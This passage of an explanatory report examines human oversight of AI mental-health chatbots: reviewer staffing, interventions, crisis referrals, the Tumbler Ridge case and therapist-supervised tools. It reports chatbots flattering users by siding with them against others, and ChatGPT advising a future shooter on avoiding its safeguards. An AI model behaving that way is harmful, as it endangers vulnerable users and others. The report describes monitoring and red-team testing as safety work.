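False alarms wear people down in a different way. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue, and a 2013 review by Sue Sendelbach and Marjorie Funk reported that 72% to 99% of clinical alarms are false. In the chat example, nearly 96% of flags are false, which is within that range. A reader who handles 45 flags in a shift would see about two real cases and might start to assume that the next flag is false too. Telling readers what happened in the cases they escalated and in those they dismissed helps them correct this. Targets for flags per hour encourage readers to dismiss flags, because that is quicker than escalating them. Gaube and colleagues warn that such productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

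Covering a language takes more reviewers than the number of speakers suggests. If 10% of the 60 flags are in Spanish, they amount to half a reviewer's work. With one Spanish-only reviewer, those flags would wait five minutes on average. A second would cut the wait to about 20 seconds, but each reviewer would be busy only a quarter of the time. Bilingual reviewers who also take English flags avoid most of this idle time. For smaller languages, machine translation may be the only way to respond quickly, but it can lose the hints that matter in a message such as Owen's.

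Coverage on Soluna, California's free coaching app for people aged 13 to 25, varies by language and time of day. According to the *2025 Impact Report* from the state's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS), the service has coaches who speak English and Spanish, and telephone-based services in more than 17 languages. It runs from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. A teenager who prefers texting in Vietnamese may therefore have to phone instead, and cannot reach a coach at midnight.

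Reading crisis chats all day can also make reviewers ill. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to content moderators who said their work had caused post-traumatic stress and other conditions. Those moderators saw graphic images as well as text, so the comparison is imperfect, but chat reviewers have the added burden that they can help and are sometimes too late. Sensible precautions include paid time away from the queue after a serious case, confidential counselling that does not go through a line manager, and the right to hand over a case that feels too close to their own experience.

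Not knowing how a case ended may be one of the harder parts of a reviewer's job. EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* (2026) describes a school counsellor in Florida, Brittani Phillips, who received a "severe" Alongside alert about an eighth grader around 7 p.m. She spent the evening on the phone with his mother and called the police. The boy is now in ninth grade and makes a point of greeting her in the hall. A reviewer at a large platform will almost never get that reassurance unless the company arranges follow-up.

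### What changes with the size of the service

A well-staffed room can get a clinician to a case in minutes. With eight first readers and four clinicians, Owen's flag would wait 17 seconds on average, the first reader would take five minutes, and the case would wait another 3.5 minutes for a clinician. The clinician would therefore start reading almost nine minutes after the flag. If Owen and the assistant kept writing at the pace of Alan's patients and chatbot, they could exchange about seven more pairs of messages in that time.

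In those minutes, the team can check the history, find a telephone number and reach someone near the user. But it cannot stop a harmful reply that the AI sends two seconds after Owen's message. Only software can act that fast, by blocking the reply, showing crisis contacts or pausing the ordinary conversation until a person arrives.

**Example – A clinic with 500 users**

In Spring Health's pilot, 8% of participants triggered an alert over two weeks. At that rate, a clinic that gave a chatbot to 500 clients would receive about 40 alerts in two weeks, or three a day, although people already in treatment might well trigger more. One reader could handle a day's alerts in 15 minutes.

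At the clinic, one of the three may arrive at 3 a.m. Staffing a seat around the clock would take five employees, who would spend nearly all their time waiting, so the clinic instead puts two clinicians on call each night. The software calls the first and, if they don't answer within five minutes, the second. Both can open the client's record, which lists the treating therapist, current medication and an emergency contact that the client has confirmed.

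Phillips's school relies on a similar arrangement, but with around 360 middle schoolers to support. She says the chatbot deals with breakups and other routine problems, which leaves her more time for pupils who are close to a crisis. But an alert may reach one person's phone while she is asleep or at the cinema. Common Sense Media advises parents to ask who receives the alerts and what happens after hours.

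Small organisations can also share a control room. Gaggle, which sells safety monitoring to schools, says its trained crisis counsellors step in when a pupil's chat with its ReachOut AI signals a safety concern. Its announcement does not give a response time or the number of pupils per counsellor, and a school would need both before signing a contract. Akron Children's, a hospital, uses Sonar similarly. According to its page *Sonar Wellbeing Coaching for Teens*, eligible patients aged 13 and older can talk to a human coach day and night about everyday stress and emotions. Shared staff solve the problem of cover but know less about each user than the school or hospital does.

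A platform with hundreds of millions of users has the opposite problem. Suppose each of the roughly 1.35 million people who may show signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT each week produces one flag, and 4.3% of all flags are real. Reviewers would receive about 31 million flags a week. At five minutes each, with no slack for surges, reading them would fill about 15,600 seats around the clock and require some 78,000 employees. With the better detector, for which 31% of flags are real, the company would still need almost 11,000 employees. Neither total includes senior clinicians.

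The platform also lacks much of what makes a small room effective. It may not know a user's real name or location, and its reviewers would need to know the emergency numbers, laws and languages of well over a hundred countries. A room with 1,000 seats and about 5,000 employees could read about two million flags a week, or 6% of the 31 million. Users would get only the automated response for the other 94%, so the company would have to decide which signs of danger are serious enough for a person to review.

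## Intervening in a conversation

A reviewer who decides that a flag is real must choose how strongly to respond. The table lists eight actions from mildest to strongest. The speeds are measured from when the reviewer opens the case, and most are rough estimates because companies rarely publish theirs.

| Action | What the overseer must know first | How fast it works | Harm if the flag was wrong |
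|---|---|---|---|
| Change the AI's instructions | What the AI has been getting wrong | Seconds, from the next reply | Small: the AI may seem stiff or oddly worried |
| Show crisis resources | The user's country and language | Seconds | Very small, though people who see them often may stop reading them |
| Pause the chat | That the AI is making things worse, and what the user will see instead | Seconds | Moderate: a lonely user loses company |
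| Send a message from a named human | Recent history, and whether the user knows that staff can read chats | Minutes | Moderate: the user finds out that a stranger has read private messages |
| Take over | The same, and that a trained person is free to stay | Minutes | Moderate: the overseer may interrupt a chat that was helping |
| Call the user | A working number, and whether others might overhear | Minutes, if the user answers | Moderate: the call may alarm the user or expose them to people at home |
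| Notify a chosen contact | That the contact has agreed, and is safe for the user | Minutes to hours | Large: the user loses control over who knows |
| Call emergency services | Where the user is, and why a milder step won't do | Minutes to hours | Very large: police at the door, perhaps a forced hospital stay, in rare cases injury or death |

Software can take the first two steps by itself. The overseer can skip or combine steps. For example, the assistant would already be showing Owen crisis contacts when the senior clinician opened his case, so the clinician could start by sending him a personal message while a colleague looked for his mother's number.

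The overseer can change the AI's instructions by adding text that the user does not see. In Owen's case, the overseer might instruct the assistant to stop agreeing that his friends are inconsiderate and to ask directly whether he is thinking about suicide. The overseer then has to read the next few replies, since the model may not follow the new instructions well. A sudden change in a companion character's manner can itself distress users. When the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role play in February 2023, many users wrote about their companions as if they had lost someone.

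A message from a named human can be short: "Hi Owen, I'm Priya, a counsellor who works with this app. Our software showed me your last few messages and I'm worried about you. Are you thinking about ending your life?" Clinicians generally advise asking this openly, and a 2014 review by Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among study participants who were asked about suicide.

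Some evidence suggests that brief contact can help. In a trial that Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom published in 2001, staff sent short, undemanding letters to people who had left hospital after a depressive or suicidal crisis and had refused or dropped further treatment. Over the first two years, fewer of them died by suicide than in a group that received no letters. Later trials of similar messages have had mixed results. Motto's patients had also met the person who wrote to them, whereas Owen has never heard of Priya.

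### Pauses and handoffs

If the chat locks right after Owen's last message, he could take it as proof that everyone would have an easier time without him. A pause should therefore come with a message that explains why the chat has stopped and what will happen next, and offers a way to reach a person immediately. If no overseer is free, the assistant's cautious replies are probably safer than a locked chat.

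More than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenagers' mental health reviewed Meta AI's replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm. Meta says it is using their feedback to make sure the chatbot acknowledges a teenager's feelings when it points to help, and does not end the conversation too abruptly. Conversations about attacking other people may instead need to be cut short. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can now end chats fixated on violence.

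Hospitals and clinics often use a "warm handoff", in which the first professional introduces the second to the patient and explains in front of the patient what the problem is. Research on handoffs from a chatbot to a counsellor is scarce, but the same idea could work like this:

1. The AI tells the user that a person is about to join, gives the person's name and explains why.
2. The counsellor greets the user and says which messages they have read, so that the user does not have to start again.
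3. The counsellor asks what the user wants to happen, and explains any step that may follow without the user's agreement.
4. Before leaving, the counsellor says who will be in touch next and whether the AI will resume.

The interface should also make clear who is writing. If Priya continued under the assistant's name, Owen might later feel tricked and would have reason to wonder who wrote each earlier reply. A stranger's arrival can still make a crisis worse, as Daum objects, but an introduction lets the user say no. The counsellor can then stay in the background and guide the AI's replies. Jacobson's remark about refused calls in the Therabot trial suggests that some users may prefer this.

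### The Alibaba experiment

The best evidence on takeovers comes from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment run from 15 to 31 August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform. The company randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI that answered routine enquiries, and 345 to answer everything themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the AI started. Only 5.8% of the chats were routine enough for the AI.

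The supervisors were remote gig workers who typically had about three chats open at once. They could watch the AI's chats in a separate window while they helped customers with non-routine problems. One monitoring program looked for frustrated customers, and another looked for requests that the AI could not handle. Either program could transfer the chat to the worker, and workers could also step in whenever they expected a problem. After a takeover, the worker finished the chat.

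Chats suitable for AI became about 15% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale, even though a human supervised them. The share of these customers who came back with the same problem within seven days showed no clear change, although it rose by 2.5 percentage points in one of the paper's additional analyses. For customers with non-routine problems, chats became 2% shorter and ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because supervising workers switched away from these chats less often. Across all chats, duration fell by 3%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

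The researchers then compared each type of takeover with similar chats that a human had handled from the start:

| What happened | Share of the AI's chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the AI's ability | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
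| The worker decided to step in | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points, weak evidence | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Wang and colleagues estimated durations on a logarithmic scale and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is inaccurate for large effects. The 40.8% they report for frustrated customers should be about 50%, and the 64.6% for chats without a takeover should be about 48%.

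Takeovers for technical reasons succeeded because the worker could supply what the AI lacked. They also came early, while most customers were still fairly calm. Takeovers for emotional reasons usually came late, after several unhelpful exchanges, and workers put less effort into them. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical takeover. They also asked for less information, offered fewer solutions and took less initiative, though their replies showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when a chat seems beyond rescue, a form of learned helplessness.

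Lower effort probably explains only part of the difference, since one message fewer is a small change. Alibaba's pay scheme may also have contributed. Workers earned a quality bonus on the non-routine chats, but the paper describes pay for the AI-suitable chats as depending only on volume, so workers earned nothing extra for the additional time an angry customer took.

The comparison also makes emotional takeovers look worse than they were. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the two groups but did not randomly assign takeovers. The researchers matched chats on features such as problem type and the tone of the customer's first message. A customer who starts calmly and becomes furious will naturally give a lower rating than the average customer who starts calmly. The experiment also had no group in which the AI continued with frustrated customers, so a takeover may still have been better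 than leaving them with the AI.

### What carries over to therapy

The finding about timing probably carries over best. Software that waits for open distress will often bring in a person only after the AI has given several bad replies. Overseers should be able to step in before an automatic flag, and they need enough free time to notice when they should. Workers at Alibaba who stepped in early had better results than those who waited for the frustration detector, although they may also have picked easier cases.

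Alibaba's workers stayed polite while doing less to help, and reviewers in control rooms could do the same. A reviewer who takes over at the end of a long, hopeless conversation could easily start sending standard phrases. Supervisors can check for this by reading what reviewers write after a takeover, but they should not judge the messages by warmth alone.

Much of the rest of the experiment may not apply to people in despair. A Taobao customer who wants a refund is usually glad to reach someone who can arrange it. A worker can't resolve despair in eight minutes, and the person may be attached to the AI rather than annoyed with it, so a takeover can feel like losing a confidant. Alibaba's workers followed scripts for refunds and deliveries, while clinicians are trained to respond to distress. The outcomes also differ, because a user might give the service one star after a therapist saved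 their life by calling an ambulance. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how often takeovers help or harm people in a mental health crisis.

### Notifying a person the user has chosen

OpenAI began to roll out a feature for adults in May 2026 that lets them decide in advance whom it may contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, in the settings. That person has a week to accept, and either of them can end the arrangement at any time.
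2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
3. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a brief email, text message or notification in the app. It says in general terms that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in and links to advice on how to talk about it.

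The contact sees none of the chat, which protects the user's privacy but leaves the contact unsure how worried to be. A sister who receives the message at work cannot tell whether to phone at lunch or leave immediately. An overseer who spoke to her could answer questions, but OpenAI describes only written notifications.

Letting users choose the contact in advance avoids some of the danger in the earlier Maoxiang example, where a woman's emergency contact was the husband she feared. She could have named a friend instead and changed the contact later. Telling the user first gives them a chance to correct a misunderstanding or make the call themselves, though it could lead someone who does not want help to close the app.

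An hour is too long for someone who may act within minutes, so ChatGPT still directs users to crisis lines and emergency services. Trusted Contact does nothing for people who never set it up, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name. At launch, OpenAI published no figures on how accurate its reviewers are or whether notifications make people safer. Owen is too young for Trusted Contact, but OpenAI can alert parents through a linked account.

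### Emergency services and welfare checks

Meta is building a way to contact emergency services if a conversation with Meta AI suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made over 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the year before it announced the plan. Meta promises that people will review flagged chats before it alerts a parent, but does not describe the review that will precede a call to emergency services. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI, by contrast, did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

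Meta's count does not show how many of these people were in danger, how many the responders found or what happened next. Ian Barnett and John Torous criticised Facebook in 2019 for publishing too little about how well its suicide prevention programme worked.

A welfare check, in which police or other responders visit someone to see whether they are safe, can save a person who is already hurt and cannot answer the phone. No trial appears to have compared such visits with a milder response to people at similar risk, so the evidence on their benefits and harms is indirect.

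In rare cases, police called to help someone kill that person. The Washington Post identified 178 people in the United States whom police shot dead between 2019 and 2021 after someone called for help on their behalf. In June 2020, a police officer killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a welfare check in New Brunswick, Canada. The risk in any one call is tiny, but a company that makes thousands of referrals a year has to take it into account.

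A visit can also lead to an involuntary hospital stay. In a 2025 study, Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy examined such stays in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Among people whom some physicians would have admitted and others would not, admission roughly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the following three months. The result is most relevant to borderline cases, which a company would report more often if it lowered its threshold. It does not show how admission affects people in clear emergencies.

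Crisis lines treat sending help without consent as a last resort. The American National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, now called 988, tells its counsellors to work with the caller and use the least invasive step that will keep them safe. In 2016, Madelyn Gould and colleagues examined 491 calls from people at imminent risk. Counsellors gained the caller's cooperation in staying safe in about 76% of calls, and sent emergency services without it in about 25%. An overseer who contacts a user after a conversation is flagged may find cooperation harder to gain, because the user did not ask for help.

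The overseer also needs to know where the user is. An IP address often gives only a town or region, and a reviewer in San Francisco cannot reach a Canadian dispatcher by dialling 911. American federal law allows companies to disclose messages if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The overseer should tell the dispatcher that the concern is suicide, repeat what the user wrote and say what is unconfirmed. The overseer should ask for a mental health team instead of the police where one is available. Responders may decline to visit, as police in England now often do unless there is an immediate risk to life.

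### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged and reviewed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The main events are well established:

- In June 2025, software flagged her account. Newser's *Before Mass Shooting, OpenAI Flagged Teen's Activity* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says that she had described scenarios of gun violence over several days and that employees debated whether to alert Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account and did not contact them.
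- She later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.
- After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), as the police confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).
- In April 2026, chief executive Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Fortune (2026).

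AJC (2026) reports that OpenAI's threshold for a police referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that human reviewers had considered a referral in June 2025 and had not found credible and imminent planning. People therefore did review the flag, and their decision depended on the rule they applied. Such a rule works well for someone who names a school and a date but poorly for someone who spends months imagining an attack, because the danger may be credible long before it is imminent.

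OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised to set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police and to improve how it detects banned users who return.

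It is unclear whether OpenAI changed the rules before the shooting. O'Leary wrote in late February that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago", and Global News asked for the exact date but got no answer. If the new rules were already in force, reviewing old bans might have led to a report in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess whether any message it had flagged in the past year should be referred to the RCMP. A company could do this whenever it changes its threshold.

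The ban alone was a weak intervention because she could open another account, and OpenAI then no longer connected her new chats with the old warning. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company now tries to ban a user's other accounts and stop new ones.

Reviewers also needed to look at what ChatGPT had written. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) describes chats, published by the magazine Mother Jones, in which the chatbot praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and advised her on avoiding its safeguards. Reviewers who see replies like these need to report a fault in the AI as well as a dangerous user.

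Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police might have found grounds to act, or might have spoken to her and left. According to an FBI complaint described in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (2026), she spent months discussing the attack on Discord with a man in Washington State, whom the FBI accuses of conspiracy to murder. OpenAI's reviewers could not see those messages, but police with a warrant could have.

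Eby wants a legal duty for AI and social media companies to report conversations about harming others. Heidi Tworek, a professor at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that platforms have no such general duty because of concerns about over-reporting and the policing of vulnerable people. Many people who write that they will kill someone don't mean it. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of those users are planning an attack. If it reported every ban, police would receive 2,000 reports for each planned attack, and officers would visit some of the other 1,999 people over a short story or a bad joke.

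Companies are reporting users to the police under rules that outsiders can't fully assess. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo points out that it gave no earlier figure for comparison. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, reported two conversations within six weeks and has published no threshold. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months. To judge a company's threshold, readers would need to know how many cases its reviewers considered, how many they referred and how often police found a real danger.

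## Therapists and coaches overseeing AI that their clients use

A therapist who gives a client an AI tool to use between sessions already knows the client, unlike a reviewer in a control room, and can tell a bad week from an ordinary one. The therapist can usually read the chats, receive alerts about possible danger and switch the tool off, so at least during working hours the therapist has the access and power that Sterz and colleagues expect of an overseer.

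Some tools also let the therapist shape what the AI does next. In the field study of *TherAIssist* (2025), an AI tool for art therapy homework, therapists met each client online for about an hour a week. The researchers encouraged them to review the client's homework history beforehand. After each session, the therapists could assign new tasks, change the principles that the AI followed in conversation and leave the client a personal message.

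If ten of a therapist's clients each have three conversations a week with the tool, and each conversation takes four minutes to read, reading them all takes two hours a week, often unpaid. Many therapists will probably skim a few conversations before a session and rely on alerts for the rest, so they need to know how good the alerts are.

### Grow Therapy's three layers

Grow Therapy has a network of more than 25,000 licensed clinicians in the United States. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* covers 352,649 conversations that therapy clients had with the company's AI coach over ten months. More than half of the clinicians had at least one client who used it.

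The first layer of oversight is design. Psychologists wrote instructions that limit the AI to reflection and practising skills between sessions. It must not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide a client through trauma or handle a crisis, and must instead refer the client to the therapist or another suitable service. Grow tests new versions in simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking higher doses of their prescribed medicine. Testers also try to trick the AI into leaving its role, and check that it does not escalate harmless chats.

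The second layer is real-time monitoring. While one language model composes a reply, a second one checks the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence by a partner and medical emergencies. The next step depends on what the second model finds:

- If it finds no problem, the client gets the reply.
- If it finds a milder concern, the AI checks on the client and offers resources. It might ask someone who describes conflict with a partner whether they feel safe at home.
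- If it finds a serious concern, such as active suicidal thoughts, the software pauses the conversation, shows the 988 crisis line and notifies the therapist in Grow's online portal. The therapist then decides whether to restore access.

This pause-and-notify rule leaves the decision to someone who knows the client. But until the therapist looks, the client could open a general assistant instead, and the therapist would not hear about it. Grow's team accepts that clients could do this but believes that most see the advantage of a supervised tool, though it gives no figures to support this.

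The third layer is continuous evaluation, in which a separate language model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Clinicians then read a selection, starting with safety events. They sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily, and add a random sample of unflagged ones to catch problems the scoring model missed.

Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. This shows that the scores help clinicians find poor conversations, but not how many they miss. If the model flags a share *f* of all conversations, and the fourfold ratio holds for all of them, then:

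share of poor conversations left unflagged = (1 − *f*) / (1 + 3*f*)

If the model flags 10% of conversations, it misses 69% of the poor ones, and if it flags 30%, it misses 37%. Grow has not published the share its model flags (*f*). Its team also does not say whether clinicians knew a conversation's score before they rated it, which could have influenced their judgment.

### Two corrections and several missing figures

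Grow's reviewers found that the safety model was sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources and interrupting their conversations unnecessarily. Someone having a panic attack may already fear they are dying, and a sudden crisis notice could make that fear worse. Grow adjusted the thresholds and reports fewer unnecessary interruptions, with no loss in detecting real concerns.

The reviewers also noticed that the coach was siding with clients in their quarrels with other people. This was partly because the client's version of events built up in the coach's memory over many turns, and the coach increasingly adopted it. Grow reduced the amount of earlier conversation available to the model, and its flattery scores improved.

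In a simulated conversation from the paper, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder, and the AI agrees that the friend is draining and suggests keeping a distance. The scoring model rated this good for empathy but unacceptable for flattery, effectiveness and boundaries, so a clinic that looked only at empathy scores would have missed these failures.

Shortening the memory also makes the coach less likely to notice a gradual decline like Owen's, so the therapist has to watch for it.

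Grow gives no numbers for either improvement. It does not report how many emergencies the safety model missed, how quickly therapists responded to alerts or whether clients' symptoms improved. It does report that clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations and sounded more motivated in 64.9%. Software made these judgments, and there was no comparison group. *Responsible AI in mental health*, a company white paper by Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, describes similar results as "early signals, not clinical proof".

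Of the five people who wrote the paper on the 352,649 conversations, three work for Grow, one advises the company and one collaborates with it on research. They had access that outsiders lack, but they chose which failures to describe. A clinic considering the tool should ask for the figures missing from the paper.

### Limbic Care and a student counselling group

Therapists choose the exercises in Limbic Care, while the company monitors the chats. In *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025) studied the app in five services of Britain's National Health Service. Patients attended online group sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, and the app guided them through their homework in conversation. Limbic's safety software checked the chats, and its research team monitored them. The study does not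 describe therapists reading the chats or receiving alerts.

Of 244 patients, 150 chose the app and 94 used worksheets. The app users' dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower and their recovery rate 25 points higher. But patients who are willing to try an app may also be more motivated to attend therapy and do the work. Among app users, those who completed more exercises attended more sessions, but this could be because people who stay in therapy have more weeks to do exercises. By the sixth week, only 19% of the app users were still using the materials.

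*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that gave 540 adults, none of them in therapy, either Limbic Care or a digital workbook for six weeks. The app group opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook group opened the workbook, and used it 3.8 times as long, but their anxiety and depression did not improve more. The better results in the NHS might be due to the therapist's involvement or to patients having chosen to use the app. Neither study can separate these explanations, because neither randomly assigned people to use the app with or without a therapist.

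In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026), clients decided which of their chatbot conversations the therapist saw. The clients were students in Timișoara, Romania, who attended four weekly group sessions and could use the chatbot in between. They could share a conversation with the therapist or flag it as inappropriate, which sent it to the therapist automatically.

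Nobody flagged anything. Based on the averages, the 17 students who completed the programme had about 74 conversations and shared 31 of them, but one student shared 26 of those. The typical student shared none. One student said the chatbot had helped during "sort of a panic attack", and another used it only in the evening and at night, when no therapist was available, but the therapist might never have heard about either.

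Privacy also helped some students, who found it easier to open up to the chatbot than to the group. Anxiety scores fell by 3 points on a 21-point scale, but there was no comparison group. The researchers excluded people with suicidal thoughts or a current disorder, so the pilot provides little evidence about emergencies.

| Tool | What the therapist can see | How a chat reaches a human | Published results |
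|---|---|---|---|
| Grow's coach | All chats of their own clients | Safety alerts, low scores, unusual length or random selection | Scores for conversations, no clinical outcomes |
| Limbic Care in the NHS | Access to chats not described | The company's monitoring | Better attendance and recovery among patients who chose the app |
| Timișoara chatbot | Chats that the client shares or flags | The client's decision | Less anxiety, with no comparison group |

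Jimini Health, an American company, also sells AI that clinicians supervise. The company's chief executive claims in Pulse 2.0's *Jimini Health* that there have been significant early gains in how well patients keep to their treatment, but many of the results have yet to appear.

### What therapists and their professional body want

For *How professional logics shape AI implementation in mental healthcare*, Rizzi, Fait and colleagues (2026) asked 40 Italian psychotherapists and 8 general practitioners to try a chatbot on their phones and discuss how they would use it. The psychotherapists saw it as a supplement to therapy and wanted the clinician to introduce it, link it to treatment goals and monitor how the client used it. The chatbot's limits had to be clear, and "someone has to remain clearly responsible" for deciding when to start and stop.

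Therapists who worked with children also wanted parents to help set up and oversee the tool. The general practitioners were more willing to recommend it as a first step for people without a therapist, provided there were clear rules on who could use it and where to refer people who needed more help.

These therapists had volunteered for a workshop on AI and tested the chatbot for only 20 minutes. They described an arrangement they would accept, but nobody has checked whether they would keep reading chats after six months with a full caseload.

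In 2025, the American Psychological Association issued ethical guidance on AI for practising psychologists that emphasises substantive oversight by clinicians. Psychologists should tell clients how they use AI, obtain informed consent, protect client data and check the accuracy of the AI's output. They remain responsible for their professional decisions, whatever the software recommends.

How much a therapist must read to meet that standard is a matter of judgment. A therapist who can open every chat but reads none provides little oversight. A sensible minimum might be to read every alert, look at a few ordinary chats before each session and ask the client how the tool has been working. The therapist should also tell the client which chats they read. Otherwise, a client who hears nothing about a message may assume the therapist has seen it and is not worried.

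### An alert at 11:40 p.m.

Suppose Owen's therapist had given him a supervised tool, and at 11:40 on Tuesday night he had written in it that everyone would have an easier time without him. The software would pause the chat and notify her, but she would be asleep and wouldn't open the portal until 8:30 the next morning, almost nine hours later. On a Friday night, the alert could wait almost 57 hours, until Monday morning. A therapist who works 40 hours a week is off duty 76% of the time.

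One solution is a separate crisis team, which Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested with Sona, a wellness chatbot, in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. Alerts came from a questionnaire or from software that scanned each chat after it ended. In the second phase of the study, counsellors first tried to contact the user an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert, though the researchers could calculate this for only 91 of the 284 alerts.

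Reaching people was much harder than responding quickly. The team made contact with 31% of the people who triggered an alert in the first phase, when it did not use text messages, and 42% in the second. One person did not respond to calls, emails or texts after their first alert. A month later, after another alert, they replied by text and described concrete plans for suicide. A counsellor contacted the county crisis service, which arranged a visit with the police. The person denied any intent to act and received information about local help.

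The team worked 24 hours a day, but only on weekdays. The researchers could schedule the questionnaire for when staff were available, but they could not schedule chats. Eight of the 50 alerts from chats came at a weekend, compared with three of the 234 from questionnaires.

A client might be more likely to answer a therapist than an unknown number, but the study did not test this. In the second phase, 60% of the people the team reached already had mental health support. A crisis team should therefore ask users when they sign up whether it may contact their therapist, and agree on how to hand over the case in the morning.

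Until then, responsibility depends largely on what each party promised. The company is responsible for making the alert system work as described. A clinic that advertises round-the-clock monitoring has to staff it. The therapist needs a plan for emergencies and has to act on an alert once she reads it. If she told Owen's family that she would watch his chats but never checked the portal, she would have little basis for blaming the software.

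Under the APA's ethics code, psychologists should make reasonable efforts to plan for times when they are unavailable. The APA's guidelines on remote therapy advise them to explain how they respond to electronic messages and to prepare for emergencies. Neither document specifies how quickly a therapist must read an alert from an AI tool.

Terms of use for mental health apps commonly state that the app is not for emergencies. This may protect the company, but it does not tell anyone who will read an alert at midnight. A contract between the company and the therapist or clinic should settle:

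- the hours when someone reads alerts, and how quickly
- who takes over at night, at weekends and when the therapist is ill or on holiday
- what that person can see, including the client's emergency contact and safety plan
- who may call the client, a relative or emergency services
- how the therapist confirms that she has received the case.

In a practice with ten therapists, each could be on call about three nights a month. A therapist who works alone can pay a crisis team to provide cover, or offer the tool without live cover and tell clients so clearly. Some clients, particularly those who have recently been suicidal, should not be given the tool without live cover.

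The message on the client's screen should be written as carefully as the contract. "Your therapist has been notified" could make Owen think that Dr Lee is reading his words and has decided not to call. It would be more honest to write, "Dr Lee will see this after 8:30 tomorrow morning. Please don't wait for her if you might hurt yourself. Call or text 988 now." If the tool also alerted his mother, it should tell him that too.

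### When the coach has no clinical training

Workplace coaching covers topics such as leadership and workload, life coaching covers personal goals, and health coaching covers habits such as diet and exercise. Anyone in the United States or Britain can legally use the title "coach", so clients cannot assume that a coach has any particular training. An AI coach may have a human coach overseeing it, only a technical support team, or nobody.

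Some people who use coaching products will still need clinical help. Sona's first group was mostly employed adults, and the researchers did not select them for symptoms. On the questionnaire, 13% reported thinking about hurting themselves or being better off dead in the previous two weeks. Of the 22 who completed a second assessment, seven had a positive result, and none of the seven had current thoughts of killing themselves. The participants came from online research panels, so the rate in a company's own workforce might be higher or lower.

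Coaching can drift into therapy through a series of reasonable questions. In one of Grow's simulated conversations, a student mentions a heavy course load. The AI asks what makes it hard, and then what getting a B would mean about her. She answers that it would show she is not good enough, and that the thought of anything less than an A makes her physically sick. The AI suggests that she explore this with her therapist. A salesman worried about missing his targets could reach the same point just as quickly with a workplace coach, and he may not have a therapist to turn to.

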